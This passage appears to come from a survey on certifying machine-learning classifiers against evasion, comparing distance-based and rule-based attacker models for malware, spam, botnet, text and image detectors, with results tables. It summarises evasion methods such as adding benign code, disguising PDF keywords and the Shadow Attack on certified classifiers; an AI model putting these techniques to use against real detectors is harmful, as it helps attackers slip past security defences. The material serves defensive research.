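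Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduce the loss with MalSets, an Android malware detector that treats an app as a set of text strings, such as permissions and function calls. A neural network converts each string into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps the largest number in each position. If two strings give (3, 0) and (1, 2), the result is (3, 2). Adding a string that gives (0, 5) raises it to (3, 5), and no addition can lower it. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers with no negative weights, so adding strings cannot lower the score either. The network that converts the strings needs no monotone constraint, so it can learn complicated patterns.

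Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on Google Play apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 new labels, and tested it over 30 months. None of the five attacks they tried evaded it, even though each could add as many as 100 pieces of harmless code. Without the restriction on the weights, the strongest attack evaded 96.5% of detections. The restriction lowered the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, from 48.1 to 38.4. Older monotone boosted trees scored 23.9.

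Reading every string helps because a monotone detector cannot flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all the same features. Herzog and colleagues find this conflict for 32% of malware when the detector uses only 10,000 features, but for 3% when it reads every string. They exclude attacks that remove or disguise features, though they acknowledge such attacks are feasible.

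### Other properties for all inputs

Chen and colleagues train classifiers that satisfy five properties on every input. Some of the properties concern low-cost features, such as the number of tweets an account has posted, which an attacker can change with almost no effort.

- **Monotonicity.** Raising a chosen feature never lowers the score. For other features, the user can require that raising them never increases it.
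- **Stability.** Changing one chosen feature by any amount moves the score by at most a constant c.
- **High confidence.** If the classifier is at least 98% confident that an input is malicious, changing low-cost features cannot make it look harmless.
- **Redundancy.** To overturn such a confident detection by changing low-cost features, the attacker has to change at least one feature in every one of several groups.
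- **Small neighbourhood.** If no feature moves by more than ε standard deviations, the score moves by at most c·ε.

Four of these properties allow changes in both directions without forcing the classifier to be constant. Stability and small neighbourhood limit the change in the score, so labels can still change near the decision threshold. High confidence and redundancy do not apply to uncertain detections.

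Chen and colleagues used black-market prices to help decide which features should be monotone. In 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts, those with names of up to four characters cost about $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those with longer names. Accounts with more followers also cost more. They therefore required the spam score never to fall as the name gets longer and never to rise with the number of followers, so that a spammer would have to buy a more expensive account to look legitimate.

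The classifier is a sum of rules. For example, one rule in a detector of websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency adds −1.99 to the score if the site does not use WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and runs at most one background process. An integer programming solver verifies a property by searching for a pair of inputs that together violate it. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for every input. Otherwise, the pair it finds becomes a constraint for further training. If a site scores lower with three background processes than with one, for instance, the next round must make the score with three at least as high as the score with one. Training alternates between adding a tree to improve accuracy and repairing violations.

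The table shows the price for detecting spam accounts on Twitter. The baseline is XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees.

| Verified property | Spam accounts detected | Legitimate accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (XGBoost) | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
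| All five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

The high-confidence property hurt performance more on spam links, raising false alarms from 1.5% to 5.4% and lowering detection from 99.0% to 97.6%. Removing the low-cost features instead lowered detection to 79.9%. Training on this dataset typically took three days, compared with about a minute for ordinary boosted trees.

Some of the verified properties are weak at the chosen settings. If the usual logistic function converts scores to confidence, 98% confidence corresponds to a score of about 3.9. Stability with c = 8, the value used for both Twitter datasets, would allow a change to one feature to lower that score to −4.1, which is less than 2% confidence. The small-neighbourhood property for spam links allows the score to change by 15. The high-confidence property is more useful, but in these experiments it covered changes to only one low-cost feature at a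 time.

### Extending a test result to nearby inputs

In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara and colleagues propose resilience, a compromise between checking a test set and checking every input. A classifier is resilient on a test input x if it is robust on x and no attack changes its prediction on any input in a neighbourhood N(x). The neighbourhood represents inputs that the evaluator could have drawn instead of x. In the experiments, it contains every vector whose features are all within ε of those of x.

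Their example tree starts by testing whether the first feature is at most 10. If it is, the tree predicts +1 when the second feature is at most 5 and −1 otherwise. An attacker can change one feature by up to 1. The tree is robust on the input (8, 6.3), because the attacker can lower the second feature only to 5.3, where the prediction is still −1. It is not resilient there for ε = 0.5, because the neighbourhood of (8, 6.3) includes (8, 5.9), which the attacker can change to (8, 4.9), where the tree predicts +1.

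Against an L∞ attacker with radius r, this kind of resilience is equivalent to ordinary robustness with radius r + ε. Steps of at most r connect x to every vector in its neighbourhood, so all these vectors get the same label, and attacks starting from them cover the ball of radius r + ε. An existing verifier could check that ball directly. The analysis by Calzavara and colleagues also handles attackers with a single budget for all features, where changing each feature uses up its own set amount. Each feature can change only once, so this way of describing attackers also covers L∞ balls.

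The analysis uses only the trees to find the region of inputs where an attack could change the prediction. A test input is resilient if the classifier is robust on it and its neighbourhood lies entirely outside this region. For ensembles, the analysis may overestimate the region, so it gives a lower bound on resilience.

Resilience can be much lower than robustness. On a dataset of sensor readings, with features scaled from 0 to 1, one tree was robust on 93.3% of test inputs against an attacker who could change one feature by up to 0.2. With ε = 0.03, the analysis could prove resilience for only 39.9%. This is close to the true figure, because random sampling found a vulnerable neighbour for nearly all the other inputs, and only 40.1% of test inputs were robust in every sample.

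One can also use the region to make an existing tree ensemble robust on every input, by having the ensemble abstain wherever an attack might change its prediction. Calzavara and colleagues prefer this to requiring stability everywhere, which they consider too strict for most classifiers. However, computing the region is slow. It took about 16 minutes on 20 threads for an ensemble of 17 small trees with eight features, and preliminary tests on images with 784 features suggested that the method may not scale that far.

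## Experiments that set the two models against each other

A clean comparison of the two attacker models would train one kind of classifier twice with the same algorithm, changing only the attack set. It would then measure exactly how robust each version is to attacks that real adversaries can carry out. Each published study does only part of this. Some change the algorithm along with the attack set, and most test only against particular attack programs, so they measure empirical rather than certified robustness.

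### Spam detectors trained on a ball or on costs

Chen and colleagues came fairly close to comparing the two attacker models directly in their 2019 work on cost-aware trees. They trained boosted trees to recognise spam links on Twitter from 25 features describing the account, the chain of redirects behind the link and the servers that host it. They used about 296,000 examples for training and 127,000 for testing.

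Under the four cost categories, lowering an account's tweet count has negligible cost, but raising it has medium cost because a very active account attracts attention. Spammers use whatever machines they can get around the world, so their redirect chains tend to cover long distances. Shortening that distance to resemble a legitimate site has high cost, while lengthening it has negligible cost.

The training box for their model M6 lets a feature move by up to 9% of its range where the cost of changing it is negligible, 6% where it is low, and 3% where it is medium or high. For comparison, they used Robust Trees, an earlier training method by Hongge Chen, Huan Zhang and others, to train three models, C1 to C3, against ordinary L∞ balls.

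Chen and colleagues measured robustness by using Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program to find the lowest-cost successful attack on each input. Under the cost measure designed for M6, moving a feature across its whole range has a cost of 1 in the negligible category, 2 in the low category and 3 in the other two. An attack with a cost of 0.09 could therefore move one negligible-cost feature by 9% of its range, or one medium-cost feature by 3%.

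| Model | Permitted changes in training | Accuracy | False positives | Spam caught at 1% false positives | Average evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | none | 99.38% | 0.89% | 99.7% | 0.009 |
| C1 | 3% for every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 81.8% | 0.070 |
| C2 | 5% for every feature | 94.51% | 7.27% | 79.1% | 0.109 |
| C3 | 10% for every feature | 91.89% | 11.96% | 69.3% | 0.133 |
| M6 | 3% to 9%, by cost | 97.82% | 2.65% | 91.6% | 0.090 |
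| M9 | 10% to 30%, by cost | 92.28% | 12.16% | 67.8% | 0.044 |

M6 is better than C1 in every column. C3, which has the widest ball, is the hardest model to evade, and it is also harder to evade than M6 under every other cost measure in the study. However, it flags 12% of legitimate links. Using domain costs therefore gives a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but not the highest robustness.

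Chen and colleagues emphasise that their best model raised the evasion cost by a factor of 10.6 over ordinary training, but this figure is for a different model, M2, and uses another cost measure. By that measure, C1, the ball-based model, raised the cost by a factor of 8, so M2's evasion cost was about 1.3 times C1's.

Even that factor may not come from the costs, because the M models also used a new training algorithm. Chen and colleagues compared this algorithm with Robust Trees on four benchmark datasets, using L∞ balls for both, and found that it increased the average distance to the nearest evasion by a factor of 1.25. M6's advantage over C1 is a factor of 1.29, so the algorithm could account for nearly all of it. The comparison does not include a model trained on the Twitter data with the new algorithm and an ordinary ball, which would have separated the two effects.

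There are other confounds:

- The natural model has 30 trees of depth up to 8, while the robust ones have 150 of depth up to 24.
- Chen and colleagues tried 19 cost-based boxes and only three balls, which gave the boxes more chances to produce a good result.
- The cost measure in the table follows the proportions of M6's own training box, although not exactly. Under their stated method, the weight for low-cost features should be 1.5, not 2.

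Among the cost-based models, the box more than tripled in width from M6 to M9, but the evasion cost fell by half. Widening the ball raised the evasion cost. Training against a larger attack set should make evasion harder, so the new algorithm may have worked poorly with large boxes.

Mistakes in the domain knowledge can make a model much easier to evade. The box for another model, M1, excludes high-cost changes on the assumption that attackers cannot make them. M1's average evasion cost is 0.099 under a measure that also forbids these changes, but 0.051 under the measure in the table, which allows them at a high cost. The second measure also assigns a lower cost to medium-cost changes, but the reduction is only a quarter, too little to explain the drop. The average for M6, which was trained with small high-cost changes allowed, falls only from 0.104 to 0.090.

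Because the integer program finds the true minimum, these measurements are stronger than those from an ordinary attack search. But Chen and colleagues report only averages, so a defender cannot tell how many spam links could get through at a given cost.

### What TREANT's results can be credited to

Calzavara and colleagues also obtained exact results in *TREANT* (2019) by enumerating representative attacks on every test record. They compared their training algorithm with Robust Trees and with adversarial boosting, a method by Kantchelian and colleagues that adds attacked examples to the training data in every round.

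Besides the census and wine data, the experiments also used 30,000 records of credit card customers in Taiwan, from which a model predicts who will default. The attacker can report a repayment delay as one month shorter, lower a bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars or raise the credit limit by 20,000. Each change uses 10 units of the attacker's budget and has a precondition. The table gives the AUC under attack for the smallest and largest budgets.

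| Dataset | Budget | Adversarial boosting | Robust Trees | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 30 | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Census | 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine | 20 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Wine | 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit | 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Credit | 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

TREANT has little or no advantage at small budgets and a clear one at large budgets. Against the strongest attacker, the paper reports a relative improvement of roughly 10% to 20% over adversarial boosting. In absolute terms, the AUC rises by 0.07 to 0.12.

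All three methods trained against the same rules and budget, and no model in the table was trained against a distance ball. The differences must therefore come from the algorithms and the models they build, so this gain is not evidence that rules are better than distances.

A small example in the paper shows what the algorithm contributes. Seven training points have target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. An ordinary tree with one test sends the first three left, where it predicts −1, and the others right, where it predicts 2, for a total squared error of 2. But the attacker can push the third point to the right, which raises the error to 5.

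TREANT accounts for that move by predicting −1.5 on the left and 1.6 on the right, which limits the error under attack to 3.7. Splitting the right side again could raise the error, because the attacker might then do more damage by leaving the third point on the left. In the example, a second split that ignores this possibility raises the error to 3.75. TREANT constrains the new predictions so that the attacker gains nothing by switching, and the error falls to 3.

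Robust Trees has no such constraint. It also evaluates only four possibilities at each split: no attack, every movable point going left, every movable point going right, and every movable point switching sides. The worst attack may be a different combination of moves.

The type of ensemble may explain some of TREANT's lead over adversarial boosting. TREANT's trees formed a random forest, and ordinary forests withstood the attacks better than ordinary boosted trees. On the wine data, attacks with half the maximum budget lowered the AUC of boosted trees by 26% to 41%, compared with 16% to 28% for forests.

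### Training on distances and testing on real files

A more direct test is to train a detector against a distance-based attacker and then attack it with real files. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) did this for malicious PDFs in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Their main attack is an evolutionary search that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file and checks that the variants are still malicious.

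Their distance-based attacker changes the feature vector directly. It trades off a more benign detector score against a penalty proportional to the squared L2 distance from the original. It therefore has no fixed radius, but a large change is worthwhile only if it improves the score enough to outweigh the penalty.

In both defences, the defender attacks malicious training files, adds the resulting variants to the training data, retrains the detector, and repeats until the attack finds nothing new or a set number of rounds has passed. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which the evolutionary search failed to evade the detector.

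| Detector | Ordinary training | Retrained on distance-based attacks | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, 6,087 features | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Structure, 961 features | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| Content, numerical features | 2% | 100% | not tested | 96% |
| Content, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

The first two detectors record which paths occur in a file's tree of objects. Distance-based training helped them considerably, but 30% to 38% of the files could still evade detection. For the detectors that use a file's metadata and content, it worked as well as training on the real attack or slightly better. The choice of features can therefore matter as much as the choice of attacker. One content detector resisted every attempt without any hardening because it recorded only whether each feature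 was zero, not its numerical value.

A conserved feature is one that an attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malware, such as the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. Tong and colleagues found eight such features among the first detector's 6,087, seven in the second detector and four in the yes-or-no content detector. They then repeated the distance-based training but did not let the attacker change these features.

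Holding the conserved features fixed, a small addition to distance-based training, raised robustness from 62% to 87% for the first detector and from 70% to 100% for the second. Without this constraint, the simulated attacker can evade detection by erasing the features that make the file dangerous. Retraining on such impossible examples presumably leads the detector to ignore useful evidence. The constraint also restored much of the accuracy on unaltered files that the detectors had lost through distance-based training.

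The detectors still need their other features. A version of the first detector that used only the eight conserved features withstood the evolutionary search completely, but performed much worse on ordinary files. Choosing the features by intuition is also risky. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the JavaScript-related features, the first detector reached 100%, but the second reached 53%, less than with no fixed features.

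Later studies of Windows malware found even less benefit from distance-based training. In 2022, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested a random forest against an evolutionary search that edits program files and checks that they still work. Before retraining, the forest correctly classified 76.3% of the altered malware. Retraining on 1,500 examples from a distance-based attack raised this to 76.8%, while retraining on 1,500 from the evolutionary search raised it to 95.2%. Making the feature vectors satisfy known constraints gave 75.8%. Quadrupling the number of distance-based examples made no difference.

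This comparison put the distance-based method at a disadvantage. A random forest has no gradient to follow, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the distance-based attacks on a separate neural network and retrained the forest on the resulting examples. These attacks also moved inputs a much shorter distance than the real attack did. The experiment shows that these particular examples were useless, but it did not test a ball large enough to contain the real attacks.

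*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result with a component of a commercial antivirus product. The component classifies reports of what a program did in an isolated environment, such as the files it wrote and the system functions it used. The attacker is a program that learns by trial and error which report entries to add or replace. It may not remove entries, and it may add system functions but not replace them. It can make up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes, although an average report has about 1,000 entries.

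| Training | Attacks that succeed: malware or not, 1,000 / 2,000 changes | Attacks that succeed: malware family, 1,000 / 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% / 80.2% | 100% / 99.8% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% / 71.8% | 99.5% / 99.8% |
| On the permitted changes | 0% / 1.6% | 0% / 0.5% |

Gradient-based training, the usual way to train against a distance ball, achieved little. Training on the permitted changes stopped nearly every attack without lowering the accuracy of about 99% on unaltered reports. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new attacker from scratch for the final test, so the detector's success did not come simply from fitting the attacker it was trained against. But the new attacker used the same learning method and the same list of changes, which favours the detector trained on those changes. The data also covered only three malware families.

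Tsingenopoulos and colleagues present a theorem as a guarantee: if the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − p, the detector is robust with probability p. This is true almost by definition, but applying it requires the best possible attacker, which training by trial and error may not find. An observed success rate of 0% is therefore only empirical evidence of robustness.

### Where distance-based training worked

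Dyrmishi and colleagues obtained the opposite result for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. They trained neural networks to recognise the traffic of three botnets and attacked them with FENCE, which updates related features together so that the traffic stays consistent. With ordinary training, the detectors withstood 0%, 85% and 71% of these attacks. After training on an unconstrained gradient attack, all three withstood 100%, the same as after training on FENCE. None of the unconstrained examples satisfied the known rules for valid traffic.

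Training on unrealistic examples also reduced ordinary performance less than training on FENCE examples did. For the first botnet, the AUC fell from 97.5% to 97.3% with unrealistic examples and to 96.6% with FENCE. For the third, it fell from 80.0% to 78.8% and 71.9%, respectively. The second detector has an AUC of only 63.5%, so its robustness is weak evidence about useful classifiers.

The subset argument offers a simple explanation. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave both attacks the same L2 limit of 12, and FENCE only adds constraints, so every FENCE attack lies in the ball that the other attack searches. The experiment is good evidence that ignoring constraints during training can be harmless, but weaker evidence about real botnet operators, who have no reason to stay within an L2 distance of 12.

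Zaro's 2026 study of intrusion detectors points the same way, since keeping the altered traffic consistent made no significant difference to the strongest search.

For text, protection was only partial. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a language model either on attacks that replace characters or on attacks that replace words with synonyms, then measured its accuracy against synonym attacks.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on character changes | Trained on synonyms |
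|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

The gain from training on character changes was between about an eighth and a third of the gain from training on synonyms. Training four times as long on new character changes never closed the gap. The synonym training also protected against a second synonym attack, so it did more than teach the model to recognise one program's output.

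However, this part of the study compares two rule-based attackers, since replacing a character and replacing a word are both transformations. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the character attack unrealistic because a spell checker caught 87% of its successful examples, compared with 7% for synonym replacement. That judgement is reasonable for a professional reviewer's text, but people who post offensive tweets often misspell words. The results do show that training on one set of transformations may give little protection against another.

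### Direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences between the three applications by comparing the direction and distance that the attacks move an input. They measure direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two attacks move the input the same way and 0 if they move it at right angles. They measure distance relative to the gap between the original input and the nearest correctly classified example of the target class, dividing the first by the second. For malware, the table uses the gradient attack.

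| Application | Similarity of direction | Size, unrealistic attack | Size, realistic attack | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | partial |
| Botnet 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | full |
| Botnet 2 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | full |
| Botnet 3 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | full |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | almost none |

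For malware, unlike the other cases, the realistic attack moves in a very different direction from the constrained feature-space attack and goes much farther. The realistic attack changes many features that record which system functions a program imports, while the constrained attack mostly changes features that count bytes.

The realistic attack's average size of 42.26 should be read with caution, because the paper appears to have swapped two standard deviations. It reports 0 for this attack and 629 for the constrained attack, whose average is 0.02. If the two are swapped, a few very large changes probably dominate the realistic attack's average.

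The account explains the difference between botnets and text less well. The realistic and unrealistic text attacks are almost identical in size and about as similar in direction, but protection was only partial. For two of the botnets, the realistic attack moved the input about four times as far as the unrealistic one, yet protection was complete. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the botnet sizes similar because the absolute difference is small, but that description hides the fourfold ratio.

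Dyrmishi and colleagues make two observations that help explain the results. Both botnet attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one port, so a detector that learned not to rely on it could stop both. The synonym attacks, by contrast, reached a wider range of sentences than the character attacks did. These explanations are plausible, but they come from only three applications, and the researchers did not test them, for example by changing the direction of an attack and checking whether protection improved.

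### Protection against other attacks

A defender who trains on a real attack may prepare for the wrong one. Tong and colleagues tested their hardened PDF detectors against five further attacks, one of which only adds features to a malicious file. They simulated this attack on feature vectors, reasoning that an attacker could easily add the corresponding objects. Most of the detectors trained on the evolutionary search missed every file when tested against it. The detectors trained on distance-based attacks that kept conserved features fixed caught every file.

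Another attack disguises keywords in a file so that the feature extraction software misses them. This attack reduced the robustness of the numerical content detector trained on the evolutionary search to 30%, but the version trained on distance-based attacks stayed at 100%. The yes-or-no content detector trained with conserved features held fixed withstood 98% of these attacks, even though they hid the conserved features. A detector that used only those features caught none of the attacks.

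So a rough model of the attacker gave broader protection than one realistic attack program did. This is an argument against training on a single program's output, but it does not apply in the same way to rule-based certificates, which cover everything the listed transformations can produce, including combinations no attack program has tried. These certificates would still miss the attack that disguises keywords if that transformation were not on the list.

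### The cost in computing time

Realistic attacks are slow, as the times measured by Dyrmishi and colleagues show.

| Application | Unrealistic attack, seconds per example | Realistic attack, seconds per example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.15 | 0.57 to 0.7 | 3.8 to 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | 0.12 | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | 0.002 | 45.3 | 22,650 |

At these rates, the 1,500 malware examples used for retraining take about 19 hours with the realistic attack and 3 seconds with the gradient attack. Nineteen hours is practical for a detector that a company retrains once a month, but not for training methods that need new attacks in every pass through the data. The constrained feature-space search took 36 seconds per example, almost as long as editing real files, and gave no protection.

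Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimated that altering and running real programs throughout one training session would take about 7 years on their equipment, mainly because each run lasts 150 seconds. They instead applied the permitted changes directly to the reports, which took 45 hours. They could do this because a defender needs only the features of the working program that an attacker would have to produce.

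The shortcut depends on knowing how a change to the program would alter its behaviour report. If a program writes a file and then runs it, replacing the file's name in one place means replacing it everywhere. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built in such dependencies and checked a few altered programs by hand. This works for behaviour reports because each permitted change has a predictable effect. The shortcut would probably be harder to use for the Windows malware detector studied by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where the realistic attack changed 266 features in every example.

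### Certified and exact results from 2026

The results so far for files, text and botnets are all empirical. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) aim for certificates by applying randomized smoothing to a Windows malware detector. They test the smoothed detector on metamorphic changes, which rewrite a program's code while preserving what it does. This combines a distance-based certificate with a test against a rule-based attacker.

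The smoothed detector divides 2,381 features into groups of about 50. It makes 50 altered copies of each program, setting a random 20% of the groups to zero in each copy and adding Gaussian noise to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. It then classifies the copies and takes a majority vote. Giri and colleagues report that this detector is more robust to rewritten malware than an ordinary one. Voting may not be the only reason, because training also differed. The smoothed detector was trained on 15 altered copies of each training program that the ordinary detector had flagged, while the ordinary detector was trained only on originals.

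Giri and colleagues derive their certificate from the votes, but with these settings the votes alone are not enough to justify one. Each feature stays visible and free of noise in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the copies. Suppose the underlying classifier flags every program as malicious unless one particular feature is exactly 0.3. Nearly all the votes for a program with the value 0.31 would be "malicious". If the attacker lowered the value to 0.3, about 72% of the votes would switch to "harmless" and the decision would change. The same happens however close the original value is to 0.3, so even a unanimous vote does not guarantee a positive radius.

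Real classifiers may be more robust than this one, but a certificate that uses only votes must hold for every classifier. RS-Del, the byte-deletion method described earlier, meets this requirement by deleting 99.5% of the bytes, so the copies rarely contain the attacker's changes. Until Giri and colleagues delete far more or use additional facts about their classifier, their results are best read as empirical.

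Exact search gives firmer evidence where it is fast enough. Zaro's solver, for example, searched for evasions of intrusion detectors inside a box that limits how far an attacker can move each permitted feature. Many vectors in the box describe impossible traffic. The solver's proofs that no evasion exists still hold, but some of the evasions it found may be impossible too. The random forest's true detection rate against attackers who stay within the largest limits could therefore be higher than the 98.8% to 99.3% given earlier.

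## What each kind of certificate leaves unproved

A certificate is a proof about a set of attacks, so how much it protects a deployed system also depends on unproved premises about attackers and inputs, any of which can be false. Users of distance-based certificates assume that attackers stay close to the original input, that every input within the certified distance has the same true label, and that a certified prediction is safe to act on. Users of rule-based certificates assume that the list of rules is complete, that the costs are right, and that the transformations leave the true label unchanged.

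### Attackers who do not stay close

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found the same assumption in well over fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may move it by at most a fixed Lp distance. They looked for a real system whose attackers need their changes to be undetectable, but found no convincing example.

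Gilmer and colleagues found many attackers with looser constraints than a distance-based model assumes. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or add a wide border to get past software that recognises copyrighted material, because viewers who have not paid will put up with the changes. Spammers who put their message in a picture design the picture from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which the paper calls the test set attack. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes this attack easier.

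The premise that an attacker must keep changes small fails most clearly for malware. Gimenez and colleagues compare malware with an email that imitates a bank. A spammer who alters the bank's logo to confuse a detector has to keep the change small, or the recipient will notice. A malware victim never looks at the program's bytes, so the attacker can change as many as they like, provided the program still works.

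Large changes can also leave an image readable. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits, a network trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only background pixels outside a narrow margin around the digit, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused a misclassification after a median of six attempts. The network had no certificate, but a certificate for radius 0.3 would not have covered these changes.

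### Labels that change inside the ball

An evaluator could widen the ball to include attacks that fall outside it, but a wider ball may also contain inputs that belong to another class. A certificate for that ball then proves that the classifier misclassifies those inputs.

A distance limit can be large enough to let an attacker remove the differences between handwritten digits. Pixel values in these images run from 0 for black to 1 for white. With an L∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust on all digits. With a radius of 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4 where a new stroke should appear, which leaves a difference of only 0.2 between the old stroke and the new one.

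Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. They wrote a program that finds a similar training image of a different digit, aligns it with the test image, and uses it to alter the test image within the radius. One of them also altered 50 images by hand, in an editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled the altered images.

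| Altered images | Share in which people saw a new digit | Share on which the network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The network kept the original label on 96% of the program's images. This is excellent robustness by the usual measure, but the original label was no longer correct for over a third of the images. Robust training seems to make this problem worse. On the images that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while none of five defended networks agreed more than 27% of the time.

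Researchers still use a radius of 0.3 as a benchmark for digits. At that radius, people saw a new digit in 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones, so even the standard ball is too large for some images. Certificates for photographs cover much smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that an L∞ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain and that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Current CIFAR-10 certificates are for 2/255 or 8/255, so the second premise is probably safe there for now, but it will become less safe if researchers certify larger radii.

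Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A perfect distance would place every input closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. A program could then classify every input correctly without machine learning, by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. The proof does not rule out a radius small enough to preserve the label of a particular input.

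### Certificates for wrong predictions

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. It doesn't show whether an attacker has already changed the current prediction. If the current prediction is right, that nearest input may be an attack, but if an attacker has already changed the prediction, the nearest input may be correctly classified.

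One example is a randomised classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75. The smoothing formula still gives every input a certified radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images so that they received both a wrong label and a certificate. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change that makes a smoothed classifier give the same wrong label to most noisy copies of the image, because agreement among the copies produces a large radius. The attack penalises rough texture, shifts in average colour and unequal changes to the three colour channels, so the changes look like soft shading even when they are large in L2. One altered picture of a black swan received the label "hook" and a large certified radius.

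The table compares the average certified radius of unaltered images with that of the altered, mislabelled ones.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

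Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images have larger radii on average at every noise level, but their figures for ImageNet show the opposite at the two higher levels. They may have missed stronger attacks there, because they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels.

The attack also worked on networks trained with interval bounds. In the table of results for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255, the larger networks certified a wrong label for about 50% of altered images, on average, and the correct label for 46% of unaltered ones. The accompanying text, however, gives about 15% for the altered images.

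Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that none of these certificates is false. The altered image lies outside the ball around the original, and the classifier gives the same wrong label to every image in the ball around the altered image.

Cullen and colleagues regard a missing certificate as the only reliable warning sign. Attacked inputs often lie near a boundary between classes, so users could also treat a small radius as a warning, but the researchers call this a heuristic without theoretical support, and the CIFAR-10 results show that an attacker can defeat it by aiming for a large radius. They also advise keeping certificates away from untrusted users, because an attacker who knows the certified radius can skip the region within it when searching, as *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) demonstrates.

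A certificate for a received input can still rule out some attacks if it covers every original from which an attacker could have produced that input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses this set, called the inverse set. Distance is symmetric, so if the attacker can move an original anywhere within a ball of fixed radius, the inverse set is a ball of the same radius around the received input. If the received input has a certified radius of r and the attacker moved the original by at most r, the attack did not change the prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, but only if it was already wrong for the original.

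Rules are often asymmetric, and checking them in the wrong direction can certify a successful attack. In the running example, the attacker lowers the first feature of (6, 8) and submits (5, 8), which changes the tree's label from −1 to +1. From (5, 8), the rules lead only to vectors with a first feature between 3 and 5 and a second between 8 and 10. The tree labels all of these +1, so an evaluator who applies the rules forwards will certify the attacker's input. An evaluator who checks the inverse set will withhold the certificate, because that set contains (6, 8), which the tree labels −1.

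Calzavara and colleagues apply the rules forwards to unaltered test records, which is correct for measuring loss under attack. A bank that wanted to certify the forms it receives would have to apply the rules backwards, because those forms may already have been altered.

### What a distance ball still provides

Defenders of distance-based certificates can reply that robustness within a ball is a minimum requirement. If an attacker can make any small change, as with pixels, a classifier that fails inside a small ball also fails against every attacker with more options. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they worry that users will mistake it for a complete one and neglect other defences.

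Meeting the minimum can also reduce ordinary accuracy. The network with the best certified accuracy at 8/255 in De Palma's comparison misclassifies 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so the test set attack would succeed on those images. Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers should treat any loss of ordinary accuracy as a loss of security.

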